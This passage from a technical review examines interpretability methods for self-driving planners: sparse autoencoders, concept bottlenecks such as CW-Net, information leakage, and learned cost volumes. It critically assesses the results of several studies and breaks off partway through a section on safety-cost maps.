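If the activations rebuilt by an autoencoder lose something important, its features describe a different planner from the one in the car. In *Driving the Wrong Way*, Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) tested this by letting a planner drive on the rebuilt activations. They studied GTRS, Nvidia's trajectory scorer, and iPad, which repeatedly refines a small set of candidate trajectories. They placed the autoencoder directly before the scoring step, where the network has one vector for each candidate.

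The table gives their results for GTRS with TopK autoencoders of different sizes. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the original activations that the autoencoder's reconstruction reproduces. The driving score comes from NAVSIM's second version and ranges from 0 to 1.

| Features in dictionary | Active at once | Explained variance | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original planner | | | 0.524 |
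| 64 | 16 | 0.965 | 0.485 |
| 128 | 32 | 0.981 | 0.418 |
| 256 (chosen) | 64 | 0.995 | 0.497 |
| 1,024 | 64 | 0.990 | 0.510 |
| 1,024 | 128 | 0.992 | 0.552 |

The chosen dictionary explained 99.5% of the variance, yet the driving score fell by 0.027. GTRS picks one of thousands of candidates, so small errors can probably change which one it picks. The score also doesn't rise steadily with explained variance. One of the largest dictionaries scored higher than the original planner, although nobody had edited any features. There is no obvious reason for a slightly inaccurate copy to drive better, so a difference of about 0.03 in either direction may mean little.

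Motzkus and Bernhard preferred a dictionary of 256 features because single features then represented the car's own speed, acceleration and route command most clearly. Larger dictionaries tended to spread this information across more features.

Reconstruction is harder in larger models. In *Interpreting Driving World Models with Spatial Block-Sparse Features*, Tao, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied three driving world models, which both predict the scene and generate the car's actions. Across nine layers, an autoencoder with 4,096 features explained 68% of the variance on average. Their method raised this to 75%. It groups directions into blocks of four, because a visual concept may vary in several ways at once, and lets each block contribute to neighbouring patches of the image. Both methods used 64 units at a time, but a block contains four numbers and an ordinary feature only one, so part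 of the gain may come from using 256 numbers instead of 64.

An autoencoder can reconstruct activations well without finding the features the network uses. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, using artificial activations built from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. When all the features were equally common, the TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them. Another type recovered only three features, although it explained about 67% of the variance. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real data, TopK recovered 43% and the other types 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common ones. If this carries over to driving, a dictionary is likely to miss the rare sights that engineers most want to check.

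Korznikov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on language models while keeping some of the autoencoders' parts at or near random values. These autoencoders scored 0.87 on automated ratings of how interpretable their features were, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of editing model behaviour. A feature that looks readable, or even changes the output, may therefore depend little on what the autoencoder learned. The same comparison would be a useful check on any driving study.

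### What the features respond to

Researchers usually name a feature by collecting the scenes in which it is strongest and looking for what they have in common. Motzkus and Bernhard also grouped features that tended to be active together. One group was active when GTRS was following another vehicle, and its features responded to different distances, types and colours of vehicle. They also computed heatmaps for individual features, but these can mislead if a feature represents the weather, the lighting or the layout of the whole scene.

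A feature can be active without supporting the decision. In one scene, a feature for yellow markings at left turns was strongly active, but it lowered the score of the chosen trajectory, which went straight. Two other features responded to the vehicle ahead at different moments, because GTRS received images from two time steps. A planner would need features like these to estimate closing speed from images, but the example doesn't show that GTRS estimates it.

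Many features remain unnamed, and Motzkus and Bernhard consider a complete, clearly labelled dictionary generally infeasible. Some features may also respond to particular places. NAVSIM contains many moments from the same drives and some locations on several dates, so a large dictionary can memorise individual scenes. Someone who saw only the scenes that activate such a feature most strongly might label it "junction" when it responds to a single junction.

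Gagvani and colleagues built their own planner and trained it on the Waymo end-to-end dataset. The planner takes one front-camera image, four seconds of the car's past motion and the intended route (straight, left or right). It generates 50 candidate trajectories and picks the one with the lowest predicted error. The autoencoder has 384 features, one for each number in the activation, and 24 are active at a time. With no more features than neurons, it cannot fully separate the features in a layer that stores many of them in superposition, but it may still find directions that are easier to read than single neurons.

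Gagvani and colleagues grouped the features by how often they were active in the same scenes and found four clusters of 27 to 64 features each. The clusters corresponded to slow straight driving, fast straight driving, left turns and right turns. By assigning each scene to its most active cluster, the researchers recovered the route intent with 98.3% accuracy, although they had not used the route intent to form the clusters.

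This is weak evidence that the features capture the scene, because the planner also received the route intent and the car's past speed as inputs. A planner that ignored the camera could have passed these along and produced much the same clusters. The overall accuracy also makes the result look stronger than it is. Accuracy was 99.8% for straight driving, 92.9% for left turns and 86.4% for right turns, which implies that between 78% and 89% of the scenes were straight, so always answering "straight" would have been right that often.

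Gagvani and colleagues got better evidence from a further experiment, in which they ran 9,000 images through the planner with every combination of the three route intents and two motion histories, standing still and driving steadily at about 6 m/s. They then divided the variation in the features among the inputs. The image accounted for 14.3% directly and another 18.5% through interactions, in which its effect depended on the intent or the past motion. The remaining 67% came from intent and past motion without the image. The features therefore depend on the image, but less than on intent and past motion. The exact shares would change with other motion histories or a different selection of images.

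Tao and colleagues used automatic tools to label objects in 300 front-camera images, then looked for the single feature or block that best marked where each kind of object was. In one version of their block dictionary, the best F1 score was 0.65 for roads, 0.32 for cars, 0.23 for trucks and buses, and 0.05 for traffic lights. Traffic lights are hard to match in this test because they are small and often share a patch of the image with the background. No single block marked them well, but the blocks together held some information about them. A simple classifier that used all the blocks told red from green with a balanced accuracy of 0.66, where guessing gives 0.5.

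### Tracing features to scores

Once a feature has a name, an engineer will want to know which parts of the decision it affects. GTRS makes this easier because it computes each sub-score in a separate output section, called a head. Motzkus and Bernhard used circuit analysis, which looks for a small set of connections that explains a particular behaviour. They began with a quick estimate of the influence of feature $i$ on head $h$:

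$$\alpha_{h,i} = \frac{\partial f_h}{\partial z_i}\,(z_i - \bar{z}_i)$$

$f_h$ is the head's output and $\bar{z}_i$ is the feature's average over the dataset, so the bracket weights the gradient by how far the feature's current value is from that average. For the most promising features, they then replaced $z_i$ with its average and recomputed the score, which measures the effect directly. Finally, they dropped links that were weak compared with the strongest link to the same head.

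They applied this to the "car ahead" features. These features were linked to every head, including the one for traffic lights, and not just to the collision and progress heads, as one would expect. A close vehicle in front often means the car is approaching a junction, so the planner seems to have learned to associate the two. That association would not help at a red light with no vehicle waiting.

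The size of this problem is unclear. Links are kept based on their strength relative to the strongest link to the same head, so even a head that hardly responds to any feature keeps at least one. NAVSIM's scores don't reveal the problem either, since the average for traffic-light compliance was already above 0.998. More reassuringly, when Motzkus and Bernhard examined trajectories that were likely to hit the vehicle ahead, the "car ahead" features had a much stronger influence on the heads for collisions and time to collision.

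The design of the heads makes this kind of analysis harder. The traffic-light head measures the absence of a violation, so it gives its highest score when there is no traffic light. Methods that search for strongly active features work better when an output rises in response to something visible. Motzkus and Bernhard therefore suggest that future planners predict violations and reverse the sign afterwards.

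Motzkus and Bernhard's finding about iPad may be more useful to an engineer. When they removed the image from its rear-facing camera, the features did not change, and they found no measurable gradient from the prediction to that image. A planner that ignores what is behind the car could make dangerous lane changes. They think other models trained on NAVSIM may neglect the rear camera too. Gradients or occlusion would have revealed the problem without a sparse autoencoder.

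### Suppressing and amplifying features

Circuit analysis measures small changes in scores. A stronger test is to change a feature and see whether the car takes a different path. To suppress a feature, researchers set its strength to zero, and to amplify it, they add to it. They can then run the rest of the planner on the rebuilt activation $Dz'$, where $z'$ is the edited list, or add only the change to the original activation:

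$$x' = x + D(z' - z)$$

In the scene with a vehicle and a red light, suppressing the vehicle feature and rebuilding the activation gives (0, 0). Adding only the change to the original activation gives (0, 0.87), which keeps the trace of the red light that the autoencoder did not capture.

Taş and Wagner (2024), in *Words in Motion*, made similar edits to networks that forecast how road users will move. They chose pairs of opposites in advance, such as low and high speed, and computed the typical difference between the activations for each pair. Adding more or less of this difference to the network's activations changed the forecast. They used sparse autoencoders to refine these differences, so that the forecast changed more evenly with the amount added.

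Motzkus and Bernhard used suppression to improve GTRS without retraining it. They chose one feature that had a negative influence on several heads and two others that were closely correlated with it, then set all three to zero.

| Score | Autoencoder, no edit | Three features suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Overall driving score | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| No at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |
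| Time to collision | 0.900 | 0.967 |
| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |

The overall score also exceeds the original planner's 0.524. The car drove more cautiously, making less progress but colliding and leaving the road less often. This shows that the features affect the plan, but it explains little, because Motzkus and Bernhard don't say what the three features represent. They also report no comparison with three randomly chosen features. Using a larger dictionary had already raised the score from 0.497 to 0.552, more than half the gain from the suppression.

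Gagvani and colleagues amplified one feature at a time in the 64 scenes where it was most active. The best feature for braking increased it by 0.72 standard deviations on average, and braking rose with the strength of the edit in all 64 scenes. But that feature was the best of 340, so they also tested whether features generally have the effects their names suggest. They used an image editor to turn green lights red or add stop signs and pedestrians, and recorded which features changed. If a feature becomes stronger when a red light appears, amplifying it should make the car brake harder.

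The effect had the expected direction in 61% of cases, compared with about 50% by chance, and the correlation between the two effects was only 0.17. For the curvature of the path, a feature's usual association with the plan predicted the direction of its effect in 40% of cases. An engineer therefore can't safely infer what a feature does from the scenes in which it is active.

Gagvani and colleagues also used the features to correct the planner's choice among its 50 candidate trajectories. They trained a small network to predict the errors in the candidates' scores, with the features as one of its inputs. This reduced the selected trajectory's average distance from the human driver's path by 3.44%, or about 5 cm. The reduction was 2.74% with the raw activation in place of the features, and 2.86% with a new encoder that started from random values. Most of the gain therefore came from adding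 a correction network, and the sparse features contributed about a centimetre. All these tests were open-loop, so they don't show whether any of the edits would improve closed-loop driving.

Tao and colleagues took 16 cases in which a world model's plan caused a crash in simulation and searched for an edit that would prevent each one, using the labelled images to shortlist blocks. In the run used to choose the edits, 15 of the 16 collisions disappeared. When they repeated each test twice with different random noise, 11 edits prevented the collision in all three runs, and six also passed every other check, such as staying on the road and making progress. They tested the edits on the same scenes they had used to find them, and, as always in NAVSIM, the traffic did not react to the car.

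In one case, the model SimWAM was about to hit a box truck. Tao and colleagues added a direction within a block that responds to the backs of cars, and the car slowed down in time. Three random directions within the same block did not prevent the crash, which suggests that the choice of direction mattered. But they had fitted this direction on another scene specifically to make the car slow down, and it also worked when they applied it away from the truck. It may therefore have triggered braking directly rather than corrected how the model represented the truck. The edit was also 10.34 times as large as the original activation, so it may have pushed the model far outside its normal range. In another case, they prevented a collision by removing a road-related block, with an edit 2.54 times the size of the activation, but one of three random alternatives also prevented it.

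### An instrument for engineers

A sparse autoencoder would make a planner grey-box if a person could read its features and the decision had to pass through them. In Motzkus and Bernhard's version of GTRS, the decision does pass through the features while the autoencoder is in place, because the heads receive only the rebuilt activation. But many of the 256 features have no reliable name, so a person can't read them, and the network that computes the features from pixels is still opaque. Tao and colleagues add their edits to the original activation, so their models can still use information that the features don't capture.

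At present, the method is a tool for studying a black box. In the braking example, an engineer could list the features that lowered candidate A's time-to-collision sub-score to 0.60. If one of them seemed to respond to brake lights, the engineer could suppress it and check whether the car still braked, which is a more precise test than a heatmap allows.

The engineer would have to repeat much of this work after each update, because a retrained planner has different activations and needs a new dictionary. Korznikov and colleagues also cite evidence that autoencoders are highly sensitive to their settings and random starting values, so even a second dictionary for the same planner may divide "car ahead" into different features.

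## Making the planner decide through named concepts

With a sparse autoencoder, engineers find features first and try to name them afterwards, and Motzkus and Bernhard could not name many of the features they found in driving planners. With a concept bottleneck, engineers start with a list of concepts, which are named properties of the scene such as "close to cyclist". The network predicts these concepts and computes its decision from the predictions alone.

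### Concepts first, decision second

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, sets out the general form. A concept encoder $g$ turns the input $x$ into concept values, usually probabilities between 0 and 1. A second function $f$ turns those values into a decision. Training minimises a loss with two parts:

$$L = L_{\text{task}}\big(f(g(x)),\, y\big) + \lambda\, L_{\text{concept}}\big(g(x),\, c\big)$$

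Here $y$ is the correct decision, $c$ is the list of correct concept labels, and $\lambda$ sets how much the concepts count. Engineers can minimise both parts together, or train $g$ on the concepts first and then train $f$ on its output.

In the braking example, suppose a planner predicts three concepts for each candidate trajectory: that the car closes on a slower vehicle, that it changes lane, and that it loses speed. Its second function could be as simple as

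$$s = 1 - 0.5\,p_{\text{closing}} - 0.3\,p_{\text{lane}} - 0.2\,p_{\text{slow}}$$

The weights and probabilities are invented.

| Candidate | Closing on slower vehicle | Changing lane | Losing speed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: keep lane and speed | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.60 |
| B: brake to 15 m/s | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.9 | **0.72** |
| C: move to the left lane | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.65 |

The car brakes because the planner gives candidate A a probability of 0.8 of closing on a slower vehicle, which lowers A's score by 0.40. An engineer can calculate that the planner would choose A if this probability were below 0.56. The engineer can also overwrite the probability, which Espinosa Zarlenga calls a concept intervention, and watch the decision change. Changing it from 0.8 to 0.2 raises A's score to 0.90, and the car holds its speed.

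But the network still computes the 0.8 from pixels, as it did the time-to-collision sub-score, and nothing in the formula shows how.

### The Concept-Wrapper Network

The Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net) has had the fullest test of any concept bottleneck in a real car so far. Researchers at MIT and the robotaxi company Motional published it in *Nature* on 2 September 2026. The driving and concept scores below come from an earlier preprint about it by Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024), *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*.

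Motional's planner is a trajectory scorer. A scene encoder summarises the surroundings as feature vectors, a generator proposes 146 candidate trajectories, and a reward layer scores them. CW-Net keeps the encoder and the generator frozen and changes only the last stage:

1. A concept classifier takes the place of the reward layer. It reads the planner's internal features and outputs values for concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist".
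2. A new reward layer receives the concept values and scores the candidates from them.
3. The car drives the candidate with the highest score, and a display shows the concepts as it does so.

The training loss has the two parts given above, but its target is the original planner's behaviour instead of the correct decision. The new reward layer therefore learns to copy the old planner, including its mistakes, and the classifier learns to match the concept labels. The training set has 130 million examples, each with several labelled concepts, according to *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* (MIT News, 2026).

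CW-Net changed the driving metrics on nuPlan by less than 1%, a good result for a method that replaces the part of the planner that makes the choice. But these metrics are averages, and two planners with the same average can fail in different scenes. An engineer who wants to use CW-Net to explain the original planner needs the two to agree in each scene, especially where the original goes wrong.

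### Parked cars, a cone and a cyclist

Kenny and colleagues then ran CW-Net on a Motional test vehicle on a private track, with a safety driver behind the wheel. *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, which Tomov (2026) wrote for Motional, reports that the team used an earlier experimental planner with "notable gaps". Those gaps made the planner a good subject for explanation, but the results may not carry over to one whose failures are rarer and less regular.

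For one test among parked cars, Kenny and colleagues used a parallel version of CW-Net, in which the concept classifier ran beside the planner and the original reward layer still made the decision. The concepts the driver saw were therefore a post hoc explanation, and the planner may have acted on something else. Tomov's general description, in which the final stage acts only on the concepts, doesn't apply to this test.

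In the second test, the car kept stopping near a traffic cone, and the driver assumed that the cone was the reason. When the researchers removed the cone, the car still stopped. The display had shown "approaching stopped vehicle", although the road ahead was empty. Tomov describes the planner as "hallucinating" a vehicle because of its training data.

Removing the cone was an intervention that refuted the driver's explanation without any help from CW-Net. It doesn't by itself confirm CW-Net's explanation, that the car stopped because the planner represented a stopped vehicle ahead. Confirming that would require setting the "approaching stopped vehicle" value to zero at the same spot and seeing whether the car drove on. If it did, that value caused the stop in CW-Net. The original planner might still have stopped for a different reason, because the concept classifier is a new component that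 makes its own errors.

In the third test the car stopped reliably for a cyclist, so the driver believed that the planner took cyclists into account. CW-Net's concepts indicated that it did not. According to MIT News, the planner had chosen a trajectory that would have hit the cyclist, and a separate emergency braking procedure stopped the car. Tomov adds that the vehicle as a whole detected the cyclist, but the planner didn't use that detection in its decisions. The driver became more cautious around the cyclist, and later analysis showed that this was justified.

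The display was useful here because an outside observer could not have seen this from the car's behavior, which was correct every time. But the driver learned it from the absence of a concept. A missing "close to cyclist" signal can mean either that the planner ignores the cyclist or that the classifier failed to detect one, and follow-up analysis was needed to determine which.

Kenny and colleagues dropped a fourth case after the trajectory generator failed. CW-Net explains how the planner chooses among candidate trajectories, so it helps little when the generator never proposes a good one. The generator is fairly transparent, since hand-written rules produce 143 of the 146 candidates. Most of the remaining opacity is in the scene encoder and the concept classifier.

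The track tests covered only a few situations, all with a safety driver. In the preprint's online study, 120 participants tried to predict what an automated car would do. MIT News describes online studies with non-experts, based on real driving situations from Las Vegas, in which the explanations significantly improved people's predictions. Prediction is worth measuring because a driver who can foresee a failure has time to act. But better predictions are only weak evidence that the explanations are accurate, because a display that reliably lit up before every unnecessary stop would help people predict those stops even if the words on it were wrong.

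### A concept that is usually wrong

The preprint reports a concept recall of 77% and a precision of 23%. The classifier therefore finds about three quarters of the real cases, but more than three quarters of its detections are of concepts labeled as absent.

These figures are better than they sound, because most concepts are rare. Suppose a cyclist is close in 100 of 10,000 scenes. With a recall of 77%, the classifier finds 77 of them, and with a precision of 23%, it raises about 335 alarms, of which 258 are false. It therefore raises a false alarm in only 2.6% of the scenes without a close cyclist and is right in 97% of all scenes. MIT News can fairly describe the concepts as accurate, even though most of the alarms a driver saw on the display would be false.

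Kenny, the study's first author, told MIT News that CW-Net is "causally faithful in how it makes decisions". This can still be true in a narrow sense despite the low precision. If the new reward layer receives only concept values, then whatever made the car stop acted through those values, whether or not they were correct. "Approaching stopped vehicle" can therefore explain why the car stopped even when there was no stopped vehicle, as may have happened at the cone.

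Tomov makes the stronger claim that if the car brakes, a concept triggered it and the car can display which one. This is true only if the value labelled "approaching stopped vehicle" represents a stopped vehicle. If the value is high in many scenes without one, it may represent something broader, such as a narrowing road, a junction or any place where the training cars often stood still. The display would then show the driver the wrong reason for the stop, even though it correctly identified which value caused it.

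The reward layer also copies the original planner surprisingly closely, given how error-prone the classifier feeding it is. If each value carried only the information its name implies, false alarms would probably make the car brake where the original planner did not, and the driving scores would suffer. nuPlan's scoring may penalize such differences only lightly, and the values may also carry more information than their names imply.

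### Information leakage

Researchers call this second possibility information leakage. A network can use the many decimal places of a probability to pass along facts that no concept on the list describes.

In the braking example, suppose the planner gives candidate A a 0.60 probability of closing when the brake lights of the vehicle ahead are on and 0.52 when they are off. With the lights on, A scores 0.70 and B scores 0.72, so the car brakes. With the lights off, A scores 0.74 and B still scores 0.72, so the car keeps its speed. A display that shows every concept above 0.5 would show "closing on slower vehicle" both times, even though the brake lights changed the decision by changing that concept's probability.

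Training can encourage this. If engineers minimise both parts of the loss together, the encoder is rewarded for any hidden signal that improves the decision, as long as the concept predictions stay about right. Espinosa Zarlenga defines two forms of leakage by mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reveals about another. Task leakage occurs when

$$I(\hat{C}_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)$$

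so that the predicted concept $\hat{C}_i$ reveals more about the decision $Y$ than the true concept $C_i$ would. Inter-concept leakage is the same excess measured against another concept, for example if the cyclist value also encodes whether it is raining.

Ordinary driving tests won't expose leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out that it is hard to detect because it doesn't hurt a model's performance, and in a planner it would tend to improve the score. Researchers have therefore devised separate tests. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) retrained models after shuffling the concept labels among the images, which cut any link between a label and the picture. A model that still classifies the images well after this must be getting its information from something other than the concepts' meaning. One popular design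 that learns its concepts without human labels leaked strongly, because its final layer predicted the class from the exact concept values.

A model can get a low leakage score because its decision doesn't depend on its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares leakage in four designs, measured as how much more the predicted concepts reveal about the answer than the true concepts do. A standard concept bottleneck scored 0.052, and the leakiest design scored 0.108. The design with the lowest score, 0.002, leaked so little because it predicts the answer from the image and not from its concepts.

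The simplest remedy is to round each concept to 0 or 1 before computing the decision, which *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes as a hard bottleneck. In the example, 0.60 and 0.52 would both become 1, so the brake lights could no longer change the outcome. But the planner would also treat closing speeds of 2 m/s and 10 m/s alike, unless someone added a concept for each range of speeds.

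Espinosa Zarlenga argues that, contrary to the usual view, some leakage is benign as long as correcting a concept still improves the decision. No list of concepts covers everything a task requires, so a model confined to the list must either perform worse or carry the missing information some other way. Training can encourage the model to benefit from corrections by also minimising the task loss with all concepts set to their true values. The argument about incompleteness is strong for driving, since readability doesn't make a planner safer if its concept list omits mattresses and it therefore can't react to a loose one on the car ahead.

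But this argument is about accuracy and correction, and an assessor also wants to follow the model's reasoning. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that a user can't fully reconstruct the reasoning of a leaky model, but replies that an incomplete model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions either. That reply is less convincing for a hard bottleneck, because its decision depends only on its concepts. Those concepts may describe the road badly, but an assessor can at least find out where the list of concepts is too short.

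### Do the active concepts carry the decision?

*Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (Rountree, Verma and colleagues, November 2026) directly tests CW-Net's design. It comes from a group at MIT that includes Julie Shah, one of CW-Net's two senior authors. The group did not have Motional's planner and instead used CW-Net's architecture on a simulated aircraft that follows another aircraft, and on CarRacing, a simple game in which a car drives round a track.

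The researchers combined concept values from different but similar inputs into hybrid sets, then passed these through the decision layer to see how far each concept moved the output. They then measured what share of the total effect came from active concepts, meaning those labelled as present. For the aircraft, two of the four concepts are active at any time, such as "climb" and "lead pursuit". In CarRacing, one of three is active: left, right or straight.

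| Task | Share expected if spread evenly | CW-Net | New design | New design with causal training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 50% | 50.0% | 88.1% | 94.5% |
| CarRacing | 33% | 33.1% | 87.5% | 89.8% |

CW-Net predicted the concepts correctly at least 90% of the time in both tasks, but its active concepts had no more influence on its decisions than the inactive ones. Rountree and colleagues conclude that predicting concepts accurately does not make a model's decisions depend on them.

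An absent concept can be a good reason for a decision. For example, a driver holds speed because there is no vehicle ahead and no red light. Each concept in CW-Net is a single number, and the reward layer can validly use a value near zero. The result therefore doesn't show that CW-Net bypasses its concepts, but it does show that a display of the active concepts, which is what the safety driver saw, can leave out half or more of what determined the output.

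Their own design, CCW-Net, removes the problem through its architecture. It represents each concept as a vector whose length encodes whether the concept is present and whose direction encodes how, so an absent concept has a length near zero and contributes almost nothing. Additional training terms push the inactive concepts' effect towards zero, require the active ones to reproduce the output, and make the contributions add up. The table shows that most of the improvement came from the architecture rather than these terms.

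In CarRacing, CCW-Net copied the original controller's actions less accurately than CW-Net did, with an error of 0.042 against 0.0015, although both got round the track. A vector of 16 numbers, which CCW-Net used for the aircraft, can also encode far more information outside the listed concepts than a single probability can. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* notes that richer concept representations tend to leak more. A planner built this way could correctly attribute its braking to "vehicle ahead" while the direction of the vector encoded whether the brake lights were on, and Rountree and colleagues' measure would count that as a success.

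One of their side experiments suggests that developers who label millions of driving scenes by machine could miss the effect of wrong labels if they monitor only concept accuracy. When the researchers made 10% of the aircraft labels wrong, concept accuracy hardly moved, from 96.4% to 96.2%, but the active concepts' share of the effect fell from 97.3% to 71.6%.

### Earlier bottlenecks and prototypes

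Before CW-Net, Echterhoff, Yan and colleagues (2023) built a concept bottleneck for driving video in *Driving through the Concept Gridlock*. They collected 643 short descriptions, such as "a photo of a car driving on a highway", partly from the language model GPT-3.5 and partly from people's notes on nuScenes scenes. An existing network that places images and text in the same space then scored how similar each video frame was to each description. A second network used the sequence of scores to predict the steering angle and the distance to the vehicle ahead.

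On highway recordings, the distance predicted from the concepts was off by 0.97 m on average, compared with 3.79 m when an ordinary image network supplied the features. An earlier black-box model did better, with an error of 0.28 m. Steering predictions from the concepts were worse than those from the ordinary image network, with an error of 0.7 against 0.03.

This may not have been much of a bottleneck. The second network also received the recent history of speed, steering and distance to the vehicle ahead, which is most of what one needs to predict the next distance. And the 643 similarity scores came from an image encoding of only 512 numbers, so they could in principle preserve all the information in it. Fewer concepts worked better. The distance error fell to 0.22 m with 100 descriptions picked at random, and on nuScenes it was 0.02 m with 48 descriptions and 4.01 m with 300. Errors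 that vary this much on a test set of about 25 scenes are weak evidence of which concepts matter.

Echterhoff and colleagues also showed crowdworkers 50 clips from each dataset, along with the three leading concepts for each clip. By majority vote, at least one concept was correct in 94% of the nuScenes clips and 90% of the highway clips. Individual workers judged all three correct only about a fifth of the time. These judgements measure how plausible the concepts are to people and don't show whether they faithfully reflect how the model decides.

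In *Enhancing Interpretability in Autonomous Driving Models*, Peng (2025) added a concept layer to an already trained driving network, a design closer to the later CW-Net. Software that finds and outlines objects produced most of the labels, so an engineer could change the list of concepts without relabelling the recordings by hand. Accuracy stayed similar or improved.

CW-Net's more direct predecessor, the Prototype-Wrapper Network, explains decisions by example. Kenny, Tucker and Shah (2023) introduced it in *Towards Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-Friendly Prototypes*. Like CW-Net, it wraps around a trained agent. People choose a few typical situations, called prototypes, for the agent's possible actions, and the wrapper forces the agent to decide based on how closely the current situation resembles them. The explanation for braking would be a picture of an earlier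 scene in which braking was right. In a user study, people given these explanations were better at the task and at judging when to trust the agent than people given standard explanations or none.

Prototypes save engineers from having to label concepts, and they can show things that are hard to put into words. But they don't show which aspect of the example matters. If the current scene resembles a stored one with a braking lorry in the rain, the network may be matching the lorry, its brake lights or the wet road. Engineers can't tell which, because the network compares internal vectors that no one can read. According to *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), choosing the examples by hand is also impractical in many domains. The paper describes a method for finding them automatically but leaves driving simulation for later work.

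### Taking the concepts from the model itself

A list of concepts that people draw up in advance may omit what the planner uses, so some recent work starts from the network's own features. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on an image classifier. For each feature, they showed GPT-4.1, a language model that can read images, the pictures in which the feature was strongest and some in which it was absent, and GPT-4.1 proposed a name.

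De Santis and colleagues did not trust these names enough to use the autoencoder's features as the bottleneck. Instead, they had GPT-4.1 label whether each concept was present in up to about 1,000 images, and trained a new concept layer on those labels. A linear formula then computed each class's score from the concepts, tuned so that about five of them accounted for 95% of the score.

| Images | Original black box | Bottleneck from its own features | Best earlier bottleneck |
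|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species | 76.7% | 73.7% | 69.1% |
| Skin lesions | 79.4% | 72.8% | 64.6% |
| Everyday objects (ImageNet) | 76.2% | 72.2% | 62.2% |

Concepts from the model clearly beat concepts from a list, but the bottleneck still lowered accuracy by 3 to 7 percentage points. Keeping leakage down also required limiting the number of concepts. When De Santis and colleagues replaced the concepts with random words, the random words did about as well as the real concepts on the bird images once about ten or more could contribute to an answer. In an earlier design that marked each concept only in images of the classes it was meant for, random words nearly matched the black box with one or two concepts per answer.

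For a driving planner, this approach would miss fewer concepts that nobody thought to name, but it would also carry over shortcuts the planner has learned. Motzkus and Bernhard's "car ahead" features, for instance, affected the score for obeying traffic lights. *Concepts from Representations* (2026), which extracts concepts in a similar way, uses a language model to discard those that describe only the background or look like shortcuts. That makes sense if the new bottleneck will make the decisions, because the discarded concepts then can't influence them. But an engineer who wants to know why the existing car stops beside a cone should keep them, because a shortcut may be the reason.

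## Maps, objects and cost scores as readable intermediate steps

A concept such as "close to cyclist" leaves out where the cyclist is and where the car could safely go. Many grey-box planners therefore produce spatial outputs, such as detected objects, a map seen from above, the predicted movement of other road users, or a cost for being at each place at each moment. Engineers still train the network as a whole, but they add training targets for these outputs so that a person can look at them next to the plan.

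Whether such outputs explain the plan depends on how the network is connected. The planner may have to use them as input, or it may compute the plan from other internal values. The outputs can look the same on a screen in both cases.

### A cost for every place and time

*End-To-End Interpretable Neural Motion Planner* (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2019) introduced an early design of this kind. Its network computes shared features from lidar data and a detailed road map. One branch uses these features to draw 3D boxes around other road users and predict where they will go. Another produces a cost volume, a stack of grids seen from above, with one grid for each time step. Each cell holds a learned cost for the car being there at that moment.

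The planner samples a varied set of physically possible trajectories, looks up the cost at each waypoint, adds the costs up and drives the cheapest trajectory:

$$C(\tau) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t(x_t, y_t), \qquad \tau^* = \arg\min_{\tau} C(\tau)$$

During training, the cells take whatever values push the total cost of the human driver's trajectory below that of the other trajectories, so nobody labels the cells by hand.

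In the braking example, suppose each cell is 10 m long and one lane wide. The table shows invented costs for three and four seconds from now, when the vehicle ahead will be about 85 m and 100 m, respectively, from the car's current position. The letters mark the cells that the three candidates pass through.

| Time and lane | 50 m | 60 m | 70 m | 80 m | 90 m | 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
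| 3 s, own lane | 0.2 (B) | 0.3 (A) | 2.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 4.0 |
| 3 s, left lane | 0.7 | 0.6 (C) | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 4 s, own lane | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 (B) | 0.9 (A) | 3.0 | 9.0 |
| 4 s, left lane | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 (C) | 0.7 | 0.8 |

Keeping speed (A) has a cost of 0.3 + 0.9 = 1.2, braking (B) has a cost of 0.5 and changing lane (C) has a cost of 1.3, so the car brakes. An engineer can trace this choice to individual cells. The planner rejects A mainly because being 80 m along after four seconds has a cost of 0.9, and it would pick A if that cost fell below 0.2.

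As with the time-to-collision sub-score, the engineer still can't see why the network computed that number. *Lift, Splat, Shoot* (2020) applied the same idea using only cameras. It scores 1,000 template trajectories with a learned cost map, and its costs have the same limitation.

### Outputs the planner must read, and outputs it can ignore

The Neural Motion Planner contains both kinds of output. It needs the cost volume to choose a trajectory, but the boxes come from a side branch and never reach the cost branch. In *Perceive, Predict, and Plan*, Sadat, Casas and colleagues (2020) warn that such a planner might ignore its own detections and drive unsafely. The screen could show a box around a pedestrian while the cost volume scores the same spot as free road.

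Sadat and colleagues rewired the design so that the planner has to use the picture. Their network predicts the probability that a vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian will occupy each 40 cm cell, at half-second steps up to five seconds ahead. The safety cost of a trajectory comes directly from these probabilities:

$$\text{safety cost} = \sum_{t,\,k} \Big( a_k\, p_{k,t} + b_k\, v_t\, q_{k,t} \Big)$$

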